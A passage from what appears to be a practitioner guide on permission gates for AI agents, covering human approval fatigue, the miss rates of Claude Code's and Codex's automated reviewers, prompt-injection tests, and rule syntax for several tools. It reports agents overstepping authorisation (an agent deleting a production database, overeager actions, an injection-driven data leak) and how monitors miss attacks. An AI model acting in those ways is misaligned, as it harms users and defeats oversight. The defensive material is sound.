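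Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of the summary statement is less certain because its adjusted result was 7.9 percentage points better than the log's, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either version.

Even with the best request, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, and they took twice as long as with the short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take 55 minutes, so a team can expect careful answers only if it asks rarely.

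### What a high approval rate means

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic put the figure at 97% in August 2026. The company links these rates to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they receive more of them.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. If 3% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 3% at random has the same approval rate but lets nearly all the harmful requests through.

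Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Users may read plans more closely than single commands, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as disliking the proposed design.

Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* argues that users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. It cites Anthropic data in which people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of turns. Watching the work and stepping in can be sensible when the agent edits a separate copy of the files, but it would not have saved the database at PocketOS, which an agent deleted in nine seconds.

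### Tests with known threats

A test of carelessness has to include requests that a careful person would refuse. Wauters (2026) included them in a browser game, described in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The data cover more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed one threat in three, and 7% approved everything. Although 35.2% caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

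Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of commands that went beyond the task, such as those that read saved cloud keys. They missed `npm run analyze` most often, approving it 64.7% of the time. It runs a script from the project's files, which in this case sent data to an outside address. The game displayed the script in a log just above the request, so a reviewer may overlook a command's effect unless the request itself states it.

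These percentages are mainly useful for comparing one kind of command with another. They don't show how often developers miss threats at work, because the players chose to take part, had little time and knew they were being tested. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in ordinary work.

In an Anthropic experiment where threats were rare, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor didn't tell testers which behaviour it was measuring. Of the testers, 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

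The testers probably did worse than the game's players partly because they had little reason to expect a threat, though the two tests differ in other ways. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Willison agrees that constantly asking people is unsafe, but he points out that the automated reviewer let 11% through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

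People can also use an "ask" rule to postpone a decision they could make in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. One group answered every request, and a second answered only those that a model forwarded. A third set its own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

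The third group chose ask for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 extra actions that came up for a decision. It blocked about 40% of all the extra actions, compared with 60% in the first group and 54% in the second. Some people may have welcomed the extra help, and Yan recruited part of the third group after random assignment had ended. But a team that already knows an action is outside the task should write deny, because the person asked may well approve it.

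### How auto mode replaces the person

Anthropic describes three main steps in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier answers most requests for the user:

1. The gate applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules. An explicit ask rule still sends the request to a person.
2. Reading and editing files in the working folder goes ahead without review, except for edits to protected files such as the harness's settings.
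3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. Claude Code withholds tool results, so hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. It also withholds the agent's own messages, which might contain a persuasive excuse for a harmful action. The classifier therefore lacks some context. For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent looks up the job's number, the classifier can't check that the number is right.

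The original version worked in two stages. A fast filter gave a yes-or-no answer and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the model considered the same information again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic published these results:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
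| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. The 17% represents about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwriting the branch's history.

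After the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Why the miss rates vary so much

Miss rates in later tests of auto mode ranged from 7% to 81%, mostly because the tests used different kinds of action. The 7% comes from synthetic attacks by the AI safety company Apollo Research, after Anthropic had used some of Apollo's findings to improve the classifier. The rate was 12% before those changes.

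The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode on 128 requests with a clear aim but an unclear target or scope. More than a third of the resulting actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The requests were deliberately difficult and the test dates from April 2026, so the current version may do better. But a team whose agent can cause harm by editing a project file needs a rule for that file, because auto mode won't review the edit.

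In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defense would allow calls that a task doesn't need, even if the agent never proposes them. They gave an irreversible call that affects other people or money 27 times the weight of a harmless read. By this measure, auto mode allowed 30% of the unnecessary access, compared with 8% to 13% for four research systems. Auto mode would also have permitted 74 of 581 attacks.

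Auto mode reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by only 3.4 percentage points. Progent, one of the research systems, did not reduce it at all when it used the same model to make its rules, and it allowed about 10% of the unnecessary access. The comparison may be unfair to auto mode, because Sharma and colleagues presented each call without the steps before it and used office and banking tasks instead of coding tasks.

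In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's Codex with its own automated reviewer. But with permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the latest Claude models. The models' own resistance therefore explains nearly all of the result, and the test is little evidence of how well the classifier works.

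### OpenAI's reviewer

Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, which judges requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

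In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code or steal data. It caught 90.2% of injections when the test also included deletions and tampering, though OpenAI considers most of the extra misses minor.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can read tool results, which Anthropic's Claude Code withholds from its classifier. The reviewer can therefore check where a job number came from, but hostile text in those results can also reach it. In their own attack tests, Trębacz and colleagues found cases where an attacker could mislead the reviewer into approving a command. They also warn that it can't detect harm inside the sandbox and may not recognise a model that is hiding its intentions. Both companies say their reviewers don't guarantee safety.

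### Asking less often and granting less

The best way to reduce approval requests is to make more actions safe to run without approval. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox removed about 93% of the possible interruptions. If routine actions still need review, OpenAI advises making a narrow change to the sandbox boundary, such as adding one scratch folder, before teaching the reviewer to approve them. Some requests will remain because a sandbox can't detect whether a report contains customer data.

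Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one that people seem to take more seriously. But the agent writes the plan before it has encountered every obstacle. At PocketOS, a plan for routine staging work would probably not have mentioned deleting a storage volume. Plan approval would have helped only if the gate had compared later actions with the plan and required approval again for anything not in it.

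For irreversible actions, a second approver who didn't request the work can catch a mistake that the first missed. If two people each approved 24.2% of unsafe actions independently, both would approve only about 6%. In practice, they read the same request and may overlook the same thing, or each may rely on the other. Giving the second approver separate evidence, such as the cloud provider's record of what is on a volume, helps.

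A time-limited grant lets the agent repeat an approved action without asking each time. It should name the action and the resource, and expire at the end of the task. Codex is stricter when a user overrides a refusal. The approval covers one retry of the exact action, and the reviewer still checks that retry. Broad grants are harder to control because people forget them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either turned permission checks off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

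For unattended work, Claude Code has a mode that treats ask as deny, as Gemini CLI does. In Claude Code's auto mode, when the agent tries to delete a critical folder such as the home folder, the terminal shows a request with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the deletion if nobody answers. After three unanswered requests, Claude Code refuses further attempts immediately. The harness should tell the agent why it refused, so that the agent can continue with other work, and keep a list of refusals for the developer to read later.

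### Choosing a person, a model or a fixed rule

| Who decides | Suitable actions | Example for the parser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The answer is always the same, and code can check the facts | Merging, changing repository settings, contacting an unlisted address |
| Model | The action is common and depends on the user's request, and another control limits the harm | Deleting temporary files that the agent may have created earlier |
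| Person | The action is rare and hard to reverse, or depends on knowledge outside the system | Adding a package, pushing after a customer's file has arrived |

A model can answer far more requests than a person without getting tired, but it should not be able to override a fixed denial. In Claude Code, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in company-managed settings for anything that must never run, because the gate applies that rule before running the classifier. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

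People should get only questions they can answer. J. Hart can decide whether the parser project should depend on a new package, but can't tell from a request whether the package contains hostile code. M. Lind's team has to check that before adding the package to the internal mirror.

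## Adapting the template and the rules to different stacks

The parser agent's policy assumes a developer's laptop, a code host and somebody nearby to answer requests. A team that runs a different agent, or the same agent somewhere else, can keep much of the reasoning. The team still has to list its assets and the possible harm to each. The groups of effects also stay the same, since deleting a cloud disk is an irreversible change and a database agent that emails a customer is communicating with the outside. Every threat still needs a limit that holds when the model is mistaken or manipulated.

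The names in the template and the rules have to change for each stack. A merge is a shell command on a laptop and a permission on the job's token on a build server, while some hosted agents cannot merge at all. Accounts, file paths and enforcement points also differ. This is easy to get wrong because a rule with the wrong name never matches, often without causing an error.

### Coding agents on developer machines

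For a coding agent, the tools field should list the product's own tool names, and the persistent files field should list the places where the product saves approvals. According to Anthropic, if a developer approves a shell command in Claude Code and chooses "don't ask again", the program adds a permanent rule to the repository's local settings. Codex saves such a rule in the developer's home folder, so an approval in one project can take effect in another. In Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent, permanently approving one web address approves its whole domain in every later session, according to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*.

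The table shows three of the parser agent's rules, translated as literally as each product allows. The translations are for a project that uses GitHub's `gh` program to manage pull requests, `pip` to install packages and `pytest` to run tests.

| Rule | Claude Code, in `settings.json` under `permissions` | Codex, in a `.rules` file |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Deny merging | `"deny": ["Bash(gh pr merge *)"]` | `prefix_rule(pattern=["gh", "pr", "merge"], decision="forbidden")` |
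| 7. Ask before installing a package | `"ask": ["Bash(pip install *)"]` | `prefix_rule(pattern=["pip", "install"], decision="prompt")` |
| 10. Allow tests when the sandbox is on | `"allow": ["Bash(pytest *)"]` | No rule |

The ban on merging works in much the same way in Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code compares the command's text with a pattern in which `*` stands for any text, and Codex compares the command's first words with a list. Neither rule matches every way of writing the command, so the team still needs the code host's branch rule. One of OpenAI's examples fails to match because an option comes between the listed words. In Codex, the rule can include a `justification`, which may appear in the refusal and can suggest what to do instead.

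The package rule works differently in Codex and Claude Code. Codex runs the approved command outside the sandbox, so the package's code could read the developer's saved logins during installation. Claude Code still runs the approved command inside the sandbox, if one is active. A team using Codex should forbid the command and keep package requests as a typed operation, which the parser team's harness already offers.

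The rule for tests applies only when they run in a sandbox, and neither file can express that condition. In Claude Code, an allow rule would still apply if someone turned the sandbox off. The team should leave it out, because Claude Code normally runs sandboxed commands without a prompt anyway. With the sandbox off, the tests would then need approval from the user or, in auto mode, the classifier. The team should also leave the rule out for Codex, where it would make the tests run outside the sandbox.

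Codex's rule files cover commands only, so the ban on changing security tests has to go elsewhere. OpenAI provides permission profiles, still in beta, which set what commands can read, write and contact. This one makes the security tests read-only:

```toml
default_permissions = "parser"

[permissions.parser]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.parser.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"tests/security" = "read"
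```

The profile does not combine with Codex's older sandbox settings. If a `sandbox_mode` line remains in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex normally uses the older settings and ignores the profile.

In Claude Code the equivalent is the deny rule `Edit(./tests/security/**)`. Without a sandbox, it applies to the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not to a test script that opens the file itself. Anthropic notes that with the sandbox on, Claude Code adds the path to the sandbox's restrictions, so the rule stops the script too. The rule must begin with `Edit`, because Claude Code accepts `Write(./tests/security/**)` but never matches an edit against it. In a user's personal settings, a single slash at the start of a path refers to the folder that holds those settings, not to the project.

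### Evaluation order and defaults

Deny rules take precedence in Claude Code and, for commands, in Codex. For files, Codex gives precedence to the rule with the more specific path, so a profile can deny a whole documents folder and still open one folder inside it. Someone used to Claude Code might expect the denial to cover everything in the folder, and a colleague's narrower entry could reopen part of it without their noticing.

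Gemini CLI uses numbers. Each rule has a priority from 0 to 999, and Google gives a formula that combines it with the level of the policy file:

```
final priority = level + priority / 1000
```

Users' rules are at level 4 and administrators' at level 5. Suppose the developer denies merging with priority 100, for a total of 4.100. Later the developer allows every `gh` command with priority 200, for a total of 4.200, so the agent can now merge. If an administrator writes the ban, even priority 0 gives it a total of 5.000, which no user's rule can reach. But on Linux and macOS, Gemini CLI ignores the standard administrators' folder unless the root account owns it and other users can't write to it, so a careless permissions change would remove the ban.

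| Product | When rules conflict | With no rules from the team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | Reading runs freely. Most shell commands need approval from the user or the classifier. The team has to turn on the sandbox |
| Codex | The strictest rule for commands, the most specific path for files | The sandbox is on, the network is off, and writing is limited to the workspace or switched off |
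| Gemini CLI | The highest final priority | Reading runs freely. Edits and shell commands need approval |
| Copilot CLI | Deny beats allow, even if the user has allowed everything | Reading runs freely. Changes need approval |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends starting Codex with write access to the workspace in folders under version control and read-only access in others, while OpenAI's sample configuration lists read-only as the default. Even with write access, Codex protects the folders that hold the project's version history and Codex's own settings. The agent can therefore edit the project's code but can't commit from inside the sandbox, which suits a team whose harness pushes the changes.

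Teams should test limits on reading separately. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, part of a guide to Codex, warns that as of April 2026 the agent could read almost anything on a computer, however the agent was configured. Permission profiles can deny reading, but given that warning, a team should check by putting a harmless file in the forbidden folder and trying to read it from the sandbox. If the read succeeds, the agent needs a container or a separate machine that doesn't hold the developer's logins.

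Developers can install add-ons for Claude Code called mods, some of which answer permission checks. Such a mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks if the machine has no company-managed settings and the session has no Team or Enterprise login. This affects personal accounts and sessions that run on an API key, including some automated ones. The parser team should therefore put its rules in managed settings, where by default a mod can't override a denial. An example file from Anthropic shows a further setting that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from users and projects, so a developer can't gradually widen the policy by approving commands.

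If the agent never needs a tool, the team can also hide it from the model. Copilot CLI has one set of options that removes tools from the model's list and another that refuses calls. Claude Code and Gemini CLI hide a tool when a deny rule names it without further conditions. Hiding a tool keeps the agent from wasting steps on calls the gate would refuse, but hiding a web tool gives little protection if the shell can still reach the network.

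The typical mistake with these products is to assume a rule works because it is in the file. In *Codex CLI 0.119.0 on Windows*, xoofee (2026) describes trying to allow common `git` commands with a rule that never matched, apparently because Codex started each command through PowerShell, the Windows shell. A failed allow rule is easy to notice because the prompts continue, but a deny rule that failed the same way could go unnoticed for months. Gemini CLI's project-level policies carry a similar risk, since Google describes them as currently non-functional.

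Automatic translation can lose rules too. TanStack's *Policy* documents an open-source toolkit that converts one policy for Claude Code, Codex, Grok Build and other harnesses. If a harness can't express a rule, the toolkit skips the rule with a warning and the run continues. Codex and Grok Build don't enforce a list of forbidden commands when the policy allows everything else. The shared specifications for gates may eventually reduce this problem. For now, a team should read the warnings and test every denial once in each product.

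### Unattended build servers

On a build server, nobody can answer a request, so every ask rule has to become a refusal or a job that waits for a person. The identities field changes most, because the developer who started the run may be asleep and the agent may share an account with the server's other work. The credentials field has to include every credential the build job can read, even those the agent's steps don't use.

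Claude Code and Codex have different settings for unattended work. Claude Code has a mode called `dontAsk`, and Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026) dates a newer option, `--permission-prompts none`, to 2 September 2026. In a non-interactive run, that option refuses any action that would otherwise lead to a prompt. Codex's `never` setting stops approval requests but leaves the sandbox in place, so it doesn't approve everything. OpenAI's example for build servers pairs `never` with a read-only sandbox, but the parser agent would need the writable sandbox because its job is to edit code. Codex can also refuse some kinds of request automatically and leave others for a person.

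The typical mistake is to switch off all the checks because a job got stuck. Codex has an option, also called `--yolo`, that removes both the sandbox and the approvals, but OpenAI doesn't recommend it. If the team runs an agent this way, the container around the job becomes the only limit, and it must not hold any credential that the agent shouldn't use.

A repository can also contain its own settings. Claude Code normally applies a project's allow rules only after a developer has trusted the folder. A non-interactive run never shows the trust prompt, so it skips the allow rules with a warning unless someone has manually marked the folder as trusted. Before an unattended run on unfamiliar code, Anthropic advises the user to decide separately which of the project's hooks and MCP servers may run. Hooks have to be turned off in the command that starts the run, because the project's settings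 can turn them back on if the user has disabled them only in their own settings.

Even with the right settings, the agent may share its surroundings with things it shouldn't touch. GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, runs everything in a job with the same level of trust by default. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that a misbehaving agent there could interfere with MCP servers, read login secrets and contact any host. GitHub's solution, called Agentic Workflows, divides the work into separate jobs:

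1. The agent runs with read-only access to the repository and writes its requests, such as a new pull request, to a file.
2. Another job checks the file for leaked secrets and malicious changes.
3. After the agent has finished, jobs with permission to write carry out the requests that the workflow permits.

According to GitHub, even a fully compromised agent can't change the repository directly under this arrangement. It can still request a harmful change, and whether that change is made depends on what the last jobs accept. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that a team can configure these jobs to merge pull requests automatically, which would remove the review that the parser team's threat model depends on.

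The parser team can use the same structure for its two ask rules. A request for a new package goes into a list for M. Lind's team, and the agent continues with other work or ends the run. The rule about customers' files becomes:

```
who:        parser-agent, overnight run
tool:       push, or open pull request
state:      the harness copied in a customer's file this session
decision:   deny, and save the change for J. Hart
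reason:     A person must check the change for customer data
```

In the morning J. Hart reads the saved change. If J. Hart approves it, a separate job pushes exactly that version. The agent doesn't have to keep running or hold a credential overnight.

Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub's own machines, and the service enforces most of its limits. GitHub lets it push to only one branch, and the agent can't run `git push` itself. It can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own draft as ready for review. The person who asked for the work can't approve the result either. By default, the project's build jobs wait until someone with write access has reviewed the code and started them. These restrictions match most of the parser team's controls, and the customer gets them without writing rules. A team that chooses to start the build jobs automatically should first remove any deployment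 credentials from them.

A read-only agent can still leak data. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, a demonstration that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. Text in a public issue steered an agent that could read other repositories, including private ones, and post public comments, so the agent had all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Limiting the agent's token to one repository or having a person review its comments before publication would have stopped the attack.

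### Cloud operations

An agent that manages cloud servers can do far more damage in one call than an agent that edits a parser. Its threat model needs to include the exact project or account for each resource, because a test database and a production database may have the same name. Backups need their own entry in the assets field because one deletion may remove them along with the database, as happened at PocketOS.

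Suppose an agent keeps a company's test environment on Google Cloud running. It has its own service account, which is an identity for a program. Google Cloud checks the account's permissions on every request, and the gate checks whether the request belongs to the task. A first division of the work might be:

| Action | Google Cloud's permissions | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a server in the test project | The agent's account has this permission | Allow, up to five times an hour |
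| Create a server in the test project | The agent's account has this permission, and a quota limits the total | Allow below a set size |
| Delete a disk in the test project | Only a separate deletion job has this permission | Ask, showing the disk's contents and latest backup |
| Change anything in the production project | The agent's account has no role there | Deny |
| Change roles or create access keys | A deny policy blocks the agent's account | Deny |

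The two columns cover different cases. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deployment that is within an agent's role but needs approval after working hours. The gate can enforce that rule, while the service's permissions still apply to calls that bypass the gate.

Those permissions are tied to the credential, though, and the agent may find another one, as the agent at PocketOS did. As with the parser agent, the team has to search the machine for access keys and keep the service account's credential in the harness. The sandbox should block direct connections to the cloud service, so every request has to go through the gate's typed operations.

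The typical mistake is to grant a role one level too high. In Google Cloud, a role on a folder or the organisation also applies to every project under it, so an administrator who grants the test agent a role at that level to save time may also give it access to production. A deny policy on the production project can block this access, because Google Cloud checks deny policies before the roles that would permit an action. The backups belong in a project where neither the agent nor the deletion job has a role.

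Creating a server also needs more thought than its effect class suggests. The agent can delete the server, so the change looks reversible, but the company still has to pay for the time it ran. A quota in the cloud service limits the bill even if the gate miscounts.

### Business applications and databases behind MCP

When an agent reaches a customer database or ticket system through MCP, the harm may come from the response. A request to list support tickets changes nothing, but the response may contain passwords, other customers' details or an injected instruction. The assets field should therefore list individual records and fields, and the trust boundary field needs separate entries for the request and the response.

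Harness rules are often too coarse for this. Claude Code can allow or deny a named MCP tool, but when it loads a settings file, it skips any MCP rule that also specifies an argument. The file can therefore allow a tool that lists tickets but can't limit it to one project. Codex always asks for approval if an MCP tool's description marks it as destructive, which helps only if whoever wrote the description was honest. Google warns against underscores in MCP server names because Gemini CLI may misread such a name, and its security rules can then fail silently.

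Millstone and colleagues at the software company Redpanda Data propose a separate checkpoint between the agent and the service, which they call Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. The party responsible for the data writes an owner policy that limits what any agent may do. Whoever builds an agent can write a second policy for it, but that policy can only narrow the owner's limits. Different people write the two policies because the builder wants the agent to be useful and may not know which records are sensitive.

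A component called a connector first translates each call into terms that the policies can use, such as the action, the resource and the fields. The checkpoint then makes a decision:

```
g = GateMeet(κ; D_S, D_A), where g is deny, defer or permit
```

Here κ is the context of the call: the agent's identity, the action, the resource, the arguments and outside facts such as the time. D_S is the set of the owner's rules that match this context, and D_A is the set of matching rules from the agent's policy. Every call starts as denied. Only an owner's rule can make it eligible, after which a rule from either set can tighten the result to defer or deny. A deferred call waits for a decision made outside the agent and is denied if none arrives.

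For a permitted call, the checkpoint can rewrite the request before it goes to the service. When the response returns, the checkpoint removes forbidden records first, then removes or masks forbidden fields and text, and finally cleans the surrounding information, such as error messages. Suppose a support assistant asks for 50 tickets with all their fields:

| | Owner's policy | Agent's policy | Result |
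|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Parser, Billing | Parser, Payroll | Parser |
| Most records per call | 100 | 500 | 50, as requested |
| Fields | Title, status, description | Title, status, customer's email | Title, status |
| Closing a ticket | Defer | Permit | Defer |

The builder tried to add Payroll, a higher record limit and customers' emails, but none of these had any effect, because for each row the checkpoint keeps only what both policies accept. The record limit is the smallest of the numbers, min(50, 100, 500) = 50. The strictest value is the same in whatever order the values are compared, so the rules can be in any order, unlike those in a list that the gate reads from top to bottom. Millstone and colleagues prove that the order doesn't matter and that the builder can't widen the owner's limits, under stated conditions. One condition is that the agent can't call the service by another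 route.

An administrator could easily overlook that an agent with no registered policy gets everything the owner permits, because D_A is empty by default and adds no restriction. A company should refuse calls from unregistered agents, or make the owner's limits strict enough to be acceptable for any of them. The checkpoint must also get the agent's identity from the platform, not from the call, because otherwise an agent could escape its policy by giving a different name.

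Unlike the parser agent, this agent learns only that a refused call failed, not which rule blocked it or why, because an explanation could reveal what the policy protects. This probably makes it harder for the agent to correct itself. An explanation is more useful for the parser agent, whose rules aren't secret.

Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, in 3,621 trials with four models. They counted a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took place. In the main comparison, the failure rate was 57.6% with only prompt instructions and 0.2% with the checkpoint. When they gave each group of related trials equal weight, they estimated a reduction of 41.2 percentage points (95% interval 27.7 to 54.9).

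The share of requests agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of that drop is deliberate, because requests for protected data should fail. When the researchers counted only useful work that exposed nothing protected, completion rose by 21.8 points with one model as judge and 19.1 with another. The tests compared the checkpoint with prompts alone, so they don't show how much it adds to a well-limited credential. They also left out the production system's write controls, long-lasting approvals and limits on totals over time. A team whose agent changes records has to test those parts itself.

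Removing a value doesn't always keep it secret. In four trials the agent reconstructed an exact value it had never received, and in another it used the number of records returned to infer something about the hidden ones. If the number of matching records is sensitive, the connector has to hide it, round it, or refuse the query.

The typical mistake in this stack is to cover the main tool and forget another route to the same data. A ticket system may also offer a search tool, an export and a feed of recent changes. Millstone and colleagues advise denying any path that the connector doesn't model, or controlling it separately. The prototype handles only complete web requests and responses. Streamed responses and the other kinds of MCP message, such as stored prompts, would need their own controls.

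### Shared computing clusters

Universities and laboratories run large simulations on clusters of linked computers called nodes. Users submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that starts each job when enough nodes are free. An agent with a researcher's login can also submit jobs, and a single command can commit thousands of node-hours. The assets field therefore has to include the computing budget, and the identities field has to include the account charged for each job. The tools field should list starting a job and cancelling one separately, because cancelling may destroy days of work.

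*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) describes a gate for such launches. The gate is part of Enclawed, a security system made by Metere's employer, a company of the same name. It allows or refuses each command before it runs, without changing the command or using a language model. It determines which program the job would run, on how many nodes, for how long and at whose expense. If the command refers to a script, the gate reads that too. Settings in the script can't raise limits set on the command line.

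The gate then compares the launch with the site's policy. The policy can list permitted programs and accounts and set the greatest number of nodes, parallel processes and hours for one job. It can also set a total budget, which prevents an agent from getting around the limit for a single job by starting many. The gate charges each job when it admits it, before anyone can know how long the job will really take, so the natural charge is the time requested:

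```
node-hours = number of nodes × hours requested
```

For example, a policy might allow at most 16 nodes and 12 hours per job, with a total budget of 500 node-hours. The largest permitted job uses 16 × 12 = 192 node-hours, so the agent can start two of these, for a total of 384. The gate rejects a third because it would bring the total to 576, even though the job is within the per-job limits. A smaller job of up to 116 node-hours could still run.

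The gate rejects any launch command it can't fully interpret, such as one with an unfamiliar option or a node count that depends on an unknown variable. It also rejects commands that change where the system looks for programs and libraries, because a permitted name might then run different code. These rules will sometimes block legitimate work. A site can first run the gate in a mode that logs its decisions without blocking anything, then check the log for ordinary scripts it would have rejected.

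If the policy file omits a list, the gate applies no limit of that kind, whereas an empty list permits nothing. An administrator who expects default deny might leave out the list of accounts and so let the agent charge its jobs to any account the researcher can use. Writing every list explicitly avoids this problem.

Metere had 16 agents work with the system while planted instructions told them to start forbidden jobs. The gate refused all 24 of the resulting launch attempts and allowed all 108 legitimate ones. If the launches were independent, these results are still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 12% and a false-block rate of up to about 3%. The agents and scripts at another site may also differ considerably from those in this test, which the gate's designer set up.

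A launch gate can't control a job once the scheduler accepts it. Enclawed therefore adds a supervisor around each of the job's processes. The processes need a short-lived permission, or lease, that several coordinating machines keep renewing. The supervisor pauses the process if the lease runs out and ends it if a hardware device on the node reports tampering. Supervision added about three seconds to the start of a 16-process simulation and didn't slow its calculations.

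The system can't check whether a permitted simulation calculates the right thing. An agent could change one number in the input file and produce a false result that looks normal, or it could misreport a correct result. Metere considers this worse than wasted computing time, since engineers may rely on the result when they design an aircraft or a medical device. Sites that use agents for such work should finalize the input files themselves and run the job under an account that the agent can't use. They should also take the result directly from the simulation's output and independently verify any number used to make a decision.

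Metere reports that at least one university centre has a simpler rule: agents may not submit or operate jobs unless a person approves each action. This is reasonable for a few large jobs a week. A study that needs hundreds of short runs would either overwhelm the approver or have to do without an agent, so a fixed budget suits it better.

### What changes in each stack

| Stack | Template fields to rewrite | Where the main limit belongs | What "ask" becomes | Typical mistake |
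|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on a developer's machine | Tool names, saved approvals, logins on the machine | Sandbox and code host | A prompt to the developer | Trusting a rule that never matches |
| Unattended build server | Identities, credentials available to the job, settings in the repository | Separate jobs for reading and writing | A refusal, or a saved change for later review | Switching off all checks so that the job finishes |
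| Cloud operations | Exact projects, backups, roles and where they apply | The cloud service's permissions, with a gate for the task | A request that a separate job carries out | Granting a role one level too high |
| Business applications and databases through MCP | Records and fields, data owner, every route to the data | A checkpoint that handles requests and responses | A held call that expires as a denial | Controlling one tool and forgetting another route |
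| Shared computing cluster | Computing budget, paying account, permitted programs | Launch gate, then a supervisor on the running job | A refusal by the gate, or a person's approval for each job | Leaving out a list and expecting a denial |

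## Testing the policy and keeping it current

In a settings file, a deny rule that never matches looks just like one that works, so a team has to try the action that each rule should stop. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a fixed table of actions with the decision the gate should return for each, and run it after every change.
2. Damage the rules on purpose, one at a time, to check that the table would reveal the fault.
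3. Run the policy on real work for a trial period in which the gate logs its decisions but doesn't enforce them.
4. Enforce the policy and review every exception.

### A table of expected decisions

The table needs harmless actions as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a gate that refused everything would pass. The most useful cases come in pairs. In some of the pairs Jing writes, two different commands have the same effect and must get the same decision. In others, similar commands have different effects and must get different decisions.

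Six cases for the parser agent might be:

| No. | Action | State | Expected decision | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit `tests/test_empty.py`, an ordinary test | The working copy is separate | Allow | 9 |
| 2 | Edit `tests/test_quotes.py`, a symbolic link to a security test | The working copy is separate | Deny | 1 |
| 3 | Push the fix to the agent's own branch | No customer's file this session | Allow | 12 |
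| 4 | Push the same fix to the same branch | The harness has copied in a customer's file | Ask | Customers' files |
| 5 | Run the test that reproduces the crash | The sandbox is on | Allow | 10 |
| 6 | Merge the agent's own pull request | Any | Deny | 4 |

Case 2 fails if the gate compares only the text of the path. Case 4 fails if the harness doesn't report the customer's file to the gate. The last column matters because a gate can return the right decision for the wrong reason. If somebody deleted the ban on merging, default deny would still block the merge, and a test that checked only the decision would pass even though the second layer of protection was gone.

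Codex has a small version of such a table. According to OpenAI, a rule can include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rules. A separate command shows the decision the rules produce for any command the team enters.

These checks cover the rules but not the rest of the system. The team should also have the harness attempt each action in a disposable repository, then check the code host to confirm that no merge happened. OpenAI advises keeping evidence of both the attempt and the result.

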